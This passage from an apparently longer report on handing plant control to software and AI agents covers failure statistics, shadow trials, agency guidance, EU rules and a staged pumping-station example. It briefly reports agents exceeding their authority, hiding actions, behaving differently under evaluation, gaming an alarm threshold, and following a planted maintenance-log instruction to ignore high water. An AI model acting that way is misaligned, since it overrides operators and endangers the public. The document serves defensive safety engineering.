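(0.05 × 1) + (0.95 × 0.01) = 0.0595 per year,

or one accident in about 17 years. The next table repeats the calculation for better protection, still with one dangerous demand a year.

| Protection | No shared cause | Shared cause in 1% of demands | Shared cause in 5% of demands |
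|---|---|---|---|
| Fails once in 100 demands | 100 years between accidents | 50 years | 17 years |
| Fails once in 1,000 demands | 1,000 years | 91 years | 20 years |
| Fails once in 10,000 demands | 10,000 years | 99 years | 20 years |

If a shared cause is present in 5 per cent of demands, making the protection a hundred times more reliable gains the owner only three years. The owner would do better to spend the money on finding shared causes like the one at Taum Sauk.

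Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a shared cause of failure. Butler and Finelli give the example of three versions of a program that vote on each answer. Each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely include no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed that the versions fail independently would predict a system failure about once in 33 million hours, which is more than 300 times too optimistic.

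Experiments have found that separately written programs fail together. In one, described by Butler and Finelli, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than they would have expected if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder to handle than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail. Plant conditions can also cause joint failures, since a freezing night strains every outdoor instrument.

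An owner therefore has to look for shared causes of failure in the design, as the FAA asked Saab to do for Leesburg. This should include checking who chose the settings for each protection and which measurements they used.

### When the past stops predicting the future

These calculations assume that the system and its use stay the same. Bishop and colleagues also require future demands to have the same mix as past ones, and they warn against using summer operation to predict winter performance. The trial of direct control at Yokkaichi took place in January and February, so it could not show how the controller would behave in August.

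A software change can invalidate the whole operating record. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do, so even a correction made for safety needs new evidence. The owner can keep counting the old hours if they can argue convincingly that the change did not make the system less safe. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes recent methods for carrying evidence across a change, which depend on assumptions about the improvement that the owner still has to justify. A controller that retrains itself every day would need such an argument every day, or a fixed limit on what each retraining can change.

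A system's operating record covers only the actions it was allowed to take, which is a problem when the next stage gives it wider authority. If software has run only the first pump, its record contains no evidence about starting the second, however many years it covers. Letting the software act without approval also removes the operators' check on its decisions. If operators refused four of 1,000 recommendations because they were dangerous, the plant may have had no accidents, but the owner should count those four as software failures when deciding whether to remove the need for approval.

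A trial can easily miss rare events. A storm that comes once in ten years on average has about a 5 per cent chance of arriving during a six-month trial. A year-long trial raises that only to about 10 per cent, so the owner has to create storm conditions in a test or a simulator, or keep a person in charge when a storm is forecast. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing machine-learning components, estimates the failure probability separately for each kind of situation. An owner who does the same can see that 5,000 hours of calm weather provide no evidence about how the system handles storms.

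A record may also look clean because staff did not record failures. Bishop and colleagues would prefer to count every failure that could have caused an accident, but note that analysts may have to count only serious accidents, which logs reliably include. In the pump example, dangerous levels occur once a year and accidents once a century, so counting the levels gives the owner a hundred times as many events to learn from. If staff record only half of such events, a clean log supports a bound of 6/t on their rate instead of 3/t. A stage gate should therefore require automatic recording of every alarm, protective shutdown and manual takeover.

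### What shadow mode can show

Shadow mode can reveal software that crashes, reads a sensor in the wrong units or gives absurd answers when data are missing. If reviewers examine 3,000 of its decisions from separate occasions and find none that would have been dangerous, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on the rate of dangerous decisions in those conditions. This assumes the reviewers would have recognised a dangerous decision. Checking whether the software's decisions agree with the existing operator's is a weaker test, because both may rely on the same faulty gauge.

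In shadow mode, the software's decisions never affect the plant, so it is tested only under conditions the operator created. Suppose it would run the pump filling a tank for two minutes longer each hour than the operator does. At 200 cubic metres an hour, each difference is less than 7 cubic metres, which looks trivial in a tank that holds 1,000, and the operator's choice restores the normal level before the next comparison. With the software in control, the extra water could reach 160 cubic metres after a day, enough to take the tank from 80 per cent full to 96 per cent. The software might detect the rising level and correct it, but the shadow trial would not have tested whether it does.

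Giving the software control would change the mixture of demands, so Bishop and colleagues' condition about that mixture would not hold. A longer shadow trial does not help, because it only adds more experience of the old mixture. It also does not show whether operators would take over from the software in time.

A simulator can feed the results of the software's decisions back to it, as far as the simulated plant resembles the real one. The owner can then give the software control of the real plant for an hour or a day at a time, with tested protection in place and an operator ready to take over. Luo and colleagues similarly alternated controllers in two cooling plants. Only the hours when the software controls the real plant count toward t in a 3/t bound on the accident rate.

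## Which safeguards carry over to AI agents

The safeguards in the earlier cases still help with an AI agent, but some rely on assumptions that may not hold for one. For example, a record of safe operation is useful only if the operator that earned it will keep running the plant, and the company that supplies an agent's language model may suddenly replace that model.

### How agents differ from earlier operators

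A new model can change an agent's behaviour even if the plant stays the same. In the UK government's 2026 cybersecurity test, almost all the unauthorised actions came from one model, so the choice of model can matter a great deal. The test is only indirect evidence about the effect of updating a model to a new version. An unchanged model's output also varies between runs, because engineers usually build in some randomness.

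An agent may also find actions that its designers did not list. In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cybersecurity agency, the user had not approved this and the agent could not undo it. METR has collected dozens of other cases. At a pumping station, an agent told to prevent high-level alarms might raise the alarm threshold instead of lowering the water level.

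Faulty sensors can mislead an AI agent just as they can mislead a learned controller that reads only numbers, but the agent can also be misled by text. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) describes examples from coding tools. In 2025 one researcher reported more than 30 vulnerabilities in over ten such tools, and a security company showed that hidden characters in a settings file could manipulate the output of two of them. An agent at a plant might read maintenance logs, emails and manuals, some of which outsiders can write in.

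Tests may also be misleading. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from six agencies in five countries, warns that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. It doesn't say how often this happens. The nearest evidence is that agents tried to hide their actions in more than half of METR's cases. Hiding actions is a different problem from recognising a test, but it can also make a trial record look better than it should.

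Finally, one model may run many sites. Suppose a company has 20 pumping stations with separate controllers, each of which fails once a year for four hours. If the failures are unrelated, three or more stations will be down together for about three seconds a year, so two technicians are nearly always enough. If one model runs all 20 stations, a bad update could stop them all on the same morning. Buying agents from several suppliers may not prevent this, since the 30 vulnerabilities in coding tools affected more than ten products.

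None of these figures comes from a plant, so they show that such behaviour happens but not how often it would happen in a control room. People have some of the same faults. A new shift crew also changes how a plant runs, and the operators Bainbridge described switched to manual control at night unless managers were present. But 20 crews are unlikely to develop the same fault at the same time.

### What each safeguard relies on

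A limited operating envelope carries over if something other than the agent enforces it. Google's local control system checked each command from the cloud against its own limits, and the same check would work on an agent's commands. A limit written into the agent's instructions is much weaker, because it relies on the same model that might misunderstand the task.

The envelope also has to cover more than it would for a conventional controller. A series of commands can do damage even if each one is harmless. For example, starting a pump every two minutes can overheat its motor, so the owner has to limit the number of starts as well as the water level. The envelope has to cover the agent's other tools too, because an agent that can send email can ask a technician to open a valve that it isn't permitted to open itself.

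Protection that works independently of the agent carries over best. A float switch cuts power to the motor whatever the agent was trying to do, which is the main answer to worries about an agent's intentions. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) cites ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that covers using non-AI safety functions with AI-controlled equipment.

This reply holds only if the agent cannot change the protection's settings and the protection does not have to act much more often than before. If an agent let the water rise dangerously ten times a year, rather than once, as in the earlier calculation, the same switch would allow an overflow every ten years instead of every 100. The switch also protects only against the danger it was built for, so it would do nothing if the agent let a town's tank run dry.

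A trial with staff present is the safeguard that carries over least well to AI agents. It relies on the operator behaving the same way after the staff leave, but model updates can change how an agent behaves, and an agent may act differently when it detects a test. The owner can reduce the problem by keeping one version of the model throughout the trial and treating any new version as a new operator. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend varying the timing and conditions of evaluations. A trial on the live plant may give an agent fewer clues that it is being tested than a simulator does, although the agent may still be able to tell whether a person is approving its commands.

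An automatic safe state needs a different trigger when an AI agent is in control. The James Clerk Maxwell Telescope closes its roof when the signals from Hilo stop, but a faulty agent may keep sending signals on time. The trigger therefore has to come from the plant, for example from a high water level, a blocked command or two gauges that disagree. The agent may also stop halfway through a job, with one valve closed and the next not yet open, so each step should leave the plant in a condition that is safe to stay in.

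Taking back control from an agent, as from any automation, requires people who can still do the job. With an agent, they must also cancel the commands it has already queued, withdraw its passwords and stop any other agents it has started. Drills should include these steps. If one model runs many sites, the company should also rehearse losing them all at once. It will probably find that each site needs an ordinary automatic controller to fall back on, because there will not be enough people to run every site by hand.

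### What the security agencies recommend

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) on 3 December with eight other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance on AI agents, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, follows that document.

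| | AI in operational technology, December 2025 | AI agents, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop | A person approves high-impact actions first, and the agent does not decide which actions those are |
| Testing | Start on test equipment, move to realistic systems outside production, and only then test on the live plant | Test in isolation, attack the agent deliberately, and evaluate it at different levels of autonomy |
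| Access | Send data out of the plant's network without giving the AI a permanent way in | Give the minimum permissions, check them at each request, and do not let agents change their own |
| Fallback | Return to ordinary automation or manual control if performance falls below set thresholds | Stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, and be able to restore an earlier version |

The December guidance is stricter about language models than about other AI. It says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. According to the guidance, predictive models are typically found in a plant's control layers and language models in its business layers, where they may work on exported data. Fraunhofer's control-room assistant, which has read-only access, is closer to that pattern than the Advanced Light Source's agent, which sends commands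 to the accelerator.

CISA and its partners suggest asking suppliers whether a product can work without a continuous internet connection, and making sure the operator can turn off its AI features. They also want staff trained to check the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses. Looking over the wall at Taum Sauk was a check of this kind.

The access rule is a problem for an owner who wants an agent to start a pump, because an agent that receives only exported data cannot do so. The owner has to build a connection for sending commands. The agencies ask the owner to approve any new connection and route it through the plant's existing protected gateway, but they do not describe how the gateway should check an agent's commands.

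The May guidance comes closer to a staged handover. It recommends giving an agent more access and independence in phases, with continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or withdraw them. But it also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Controlling a town's water supply would be hard to describe as low-risk or non-sensitive, so an owner who followed the advice closely would stop at an early stage.

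Neither document gives a number for how much evidence is enough. In a fictional example in the December guidance, a company that wants AI to predict generator failures sets targets of 25 per cent less downtime and 15 per cent lower maintenance costs, but requires only that false alarms be "rare". A stage gate also needs a numerical limit on false alarms.

Two other recommendations need care at a physical plant. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want agents to stop and ask a person when they are uncertain. That suits office work, but if an agent runs the pumps that keep a mine dry, stopping could flood the mine. They also suggest that redundant agents check each other. If the agents run on the same model, they may make the same mistake, much as separately written programs have failed together. A fixed rule or a different sensor would be a better check.

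The agencies acknowledge that gaps in current evaluation methods can make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. This supports their caution, but it also means an owner could follow all their testing advice and still not know how safe the agent is. The December guidance is voluntary.

### The EU's duties and their dates

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main duties for infrastructure do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, the duties for high-risk uses in critical infrastructure now start on 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028.

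Only some infrastructure AI counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald's account of the European Commission's draft guidelines, the system must be intended as a "safety component" in digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a system can qualify if its purpose is to prevent harm, or if its failure may endanger health, safety or property even though it has no safety purpose.

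The second way could bring a pumping agent under the Act even if its owner bought it only to save electricity. If the agent's failure could leave a hospital without water, the owner should not assume that the Act excludes the agent. The owner could perhaps argue that independent protection makes such a failure harmless, but would then have to show that the protection works.

For systems that do qualify, the Act requires documentation, robustness, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that it does not forbid fully automated operation. It requires a design that people can oversee and, where relevant, built-in limits that the system cannot override. The people who oversee the system need the competence, training and authority to do so. The Yokkaichi operators who telephoned before stopping the controller might not have met the requirement for authority.

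Liu and colleagues criticise the Act for not considering agents, which were not yet common when the EU adopted it. Its duties apply to high-risk AI systems in general, so an agent could still fall under them. But a duty to provide human oversight does not specify how many commands one person can sensibly approve in an hour.

### What an agent can do and what it may do

Staff at the oil company ExxonMobil proposed a way to set an agent's authority in July 2026. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues object that many scales of autonomy mix up an agent's abilities with its permissions. Companies keep these apart for people, since an engineer may be fully able to approve a repair and still need a manager's signature. The proposal gives an agent one level for each:

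| Level | Capability | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognises patterns and returns a result when called | Does one limited task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to help people decide | Recommends, and people act |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools to finish a task that people define | Carries out several steps under supervision |
| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Pursues a goal within fixed limits, without approval for each step |
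| 5 | Runs a whole operation and adapts to changes | Acts within set policies without routine supervision |

The owner first assesses the system's capability, which sets the highest permission level worth considering. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, the owner considers the next level down. If the risk is unacceptable even at level 1, the system needs a new design. The owner can later raise or lower the permission level without reassessing capability.

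Zheng and colleagues describe two systems in use. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It has level 4 capability but only level 3 permission, because a badly chosen repair job could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 oilfield reports a year. It can plan and use tools at level 3 but has permission only to advise, because a wrong choice of equipment cannot be undone once the equipment is down a well, and engineers often have no independent source to check the system's answers against.

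Separating an agent's authority from its capability gives an owner a reason to refuse more authority to an impressive agent. A better model lets an agent do more, but a wrong valve movement still has the same consequences. The separation also makes demotion easier, because the owner can lower a permission without proving that the agent has become less capable.

One weakness of the proposal for plants is that its capability levels describe the kind of work an agent can do, not how reliably it does it. An agent at level 4 might still make a serious mistake once a week. Level 3 permission is also broad, covering both actions that a person approves and actions the agent takes by itself, if those can be reversed or the owner can limit the harm. Zheng and colleagues accept that control commands in a chemical process are not reversible, so a plant owner should treat acting after approval and acting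 alone as separate stages.

They also leave the decision about acceptable risk to each company's existing method. Liu and colleagues offer a more explicit method that scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve points, such as reversibility, authority to act and the number of people it could harm. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest risk tier. This prevents good scores from hiding a serious danger, but an agent whose failure could affect the public would be in the top tier at almost every stage. The score is therefore a reason for caution, but it is less useful for deciding whether to move from one stage to the next. Their rule of repeating the assessment whenever the agent's capabilities, tools or setting change is more helpful.

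Neither proposal comes with evidence that it reduces accidents. ExxonMobil's staff describe how they classified their two systems, but they don't report how many errors the systems made or how many of those errors people caught.

### The case for delegating sooner

Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation for jobs that people are too slow to do, such as balancing loads on an electricity grid within milliseconds, as long as the design ensures safety. But this supports using relays and conventional controllers rather than agents built on language models, which may take seconds or minutes to choose an action. CISA and its partners warn that AI systems may not meet the timing requirements of operational technology. Agents save more time on work that takes people hours, such as preparing the accelerator experiment at Berkeley, where waiting for human approval adds little delay.

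A staff shortage is a better reason. An approval rule doesn't help when nobody is there to approve, as happened the evening Burbank's control tower had no controllers. If the alternative is no operator at all, an imperfect agent might be safer. The owner should first ask whether ordinary automation could do the job, as the December guidance advises. It should also check that it didn't cause the shortage itself, since a company that dismisses its operators after installing an agent will soon lack people who can supervise it.

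People also make serious mistakes. They set the probes too high at Taum Sauk and left the sensor lines on an abandoned pipe in the Merrimack Valley. An agent might have noticed the first error by comparing the probe drawing with the survey of the wall. But both were mistakes in planning and maintenance, and an agent could have helped by pointing them out, without controlling the pumps or valves. To argue for direct control, an owner would need to compare the errors that people and the agent make on the same decisions, and could collect that data by running the agent in shadow mode for a period.

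The objection that approval becomes routine is more serious, because it challenges the main safeguard. Suppose an agent makes 50 requests a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous. An operator then sees a dangerous request about once every 20 working days. If the operator catches 95 per cent of these, one gets through every 400 working days. If the operator's attention fades and they catch only half, one gets through every 40, although the log still records a person's approval for every command. The attention studies that Bainbridge cited suggest that some fading is likely. Sharma and Pursiainen add that a continuous stream of alerts can overload operators.

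This is a reason to ask for approval less often, but not to drop it entirely. Fixed limits can govern frequent, minor commands, while people approve the few that are hard to reverse or new to the plant. The owner can also measure the operators' attention by sending them deliberately wrong requests, with the commands disconnected, and counting how many they reject. If they miss too many, their approval should no longer count as a safeguard in the safety case.

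Human approval also has benefits beyond catching errors. CISA and its partners note that human oversight maintains the training people will need in an emergency. It also leaves a named person responsible for the decision. On balance, the evidence favours requiring human approval for consequential actions at a plant, and delegating routine ones only where independent protection has passed its tests.

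### Illustration: an agent at a water pumping station

This example and its numbers are invented to show the method. A station has two pumps, each delivering 200 cubic metres an hour to a tank that holds 1,000. The town uses 100 cubic metres an hour on average, and the nearest technician is 40 minutes away. An ordinary level controller starts the first pump when the tank is 60 per cent full and stops it at 85 per cent, which takes about ten commands a day. The owner hopes an agent can save money by planning the pumping around electricity prices, maintenance and expected demand.

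All the agent's commands go through a gateway, a small conventional controller at the station that checks them against fixed limits. A float switch at 95 per cent cuts power to both pumps through its own wiring. The agent may not at any stage change the gateway, the switch, the alarms, its own permissions or the logs.

| Stage | Permitted actions | Evidence before the stage begins | Grounds for demotion |
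|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor | Read a one-way copy of the plant's data and log what it would do | Staff have compared the gauge with the real water level, and testers have failed to send a command from the agent's computer | Any route from the agent's computer to the controls |
| 2. Advise | Recommend a command, which an operator sends | 300 logged decisions with none dangerous, plus staged tests with a stuck gauge and a false instruction in the maintenance log | A dangerous recommendation |
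| 3. Act after approval | Send a start or stop command once an operator approves it | 1,000 recommendations with none dangerous, 300 successful float-switch tests, and operators who reject at least 19 of 20 planted errors | An attempt to send a forbidden command, or operators who miss more than one planted error in 20 |
| 4. Act alone within limits | Start and stop the first pump between 50 and 85 per cent full, with at most 12 starts a day; the second pump still needs approval | A full year of requests with none dangerous, unannounced drills in which staff take over in time, and an outside reviewer's signature | A float-switch shutdown after the agent's command, a failed drill, or two gauges that disagree |

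An agent at any later stage returns to stage 1 if its model, instructions or tools change. It also returns to stage 1 if it tries to send a forbidden command, and it stays there until someone has explained the attempt. The gateway withdraws the permission automatically, in line with the May guidance, which recommends restricting an agent's permissions as soon as it behaves unexpectedly. Other failures move the agent down one stage.

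The year before stage 4 would produce about 3,600 requests. If none is dangerous, including those the operators refused, the owner can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,200 would be. At ten commands a day, that limit would still mean a dangerous command every 120 days, so a year without dangerous requests would not justify stage 4 without the float switch. Tests of the switch support a failure rate below about 1 in 100. If both rates were at these limits, the tank would overflow about once in 33 years, provided nothing can disable the agent and the switch together.

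Keeping one model for a year may be difficult because suppliers withdraw old versions. The owner would need a contract that guarantees the version stays available, or a model that runs on the company's own computers. Otherwise there might never be enough evidence to move the agent past stage 3, which would be acceptable. Stage 4 also goes beyond the agencies' current advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks.

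Suppose the agent has reached stage 4 and reads a false entry in the maintenance log with instructions to run both pumps until 6 a.m. and ignore the high level. At 2 a.m. the tank is 80 per cent full and almost nobody is using water.

1. The agent sends a start command for each pump. The gateway starts the first and holds the second for approval.
2. After 15 minutes the tank is 85 per cent full, and the gateway stops the pump.
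3. The agent tries to restart it. The gateway blocks the command, withdraws the agent's permission and alerts the operator.
4. The ordinary level controller takes over.

If the gateway had also failed, the water would have reached the float switch 30 minutes later. A technician called at the 15-minute mark could not have arrived by then.

The false entry might instead be an instruction to leave the pumps off during the day. If the agent followed it, the agent would send no command for the gateway to block, and the water level would fall from 85 to 50 per cent in three and a half hours. The gateway therefore has to act on the water level as well as on commands, and return control to the level controller at 50 per cent. The town would then still have about five hours of water if the pump did not start and the technician had to come.
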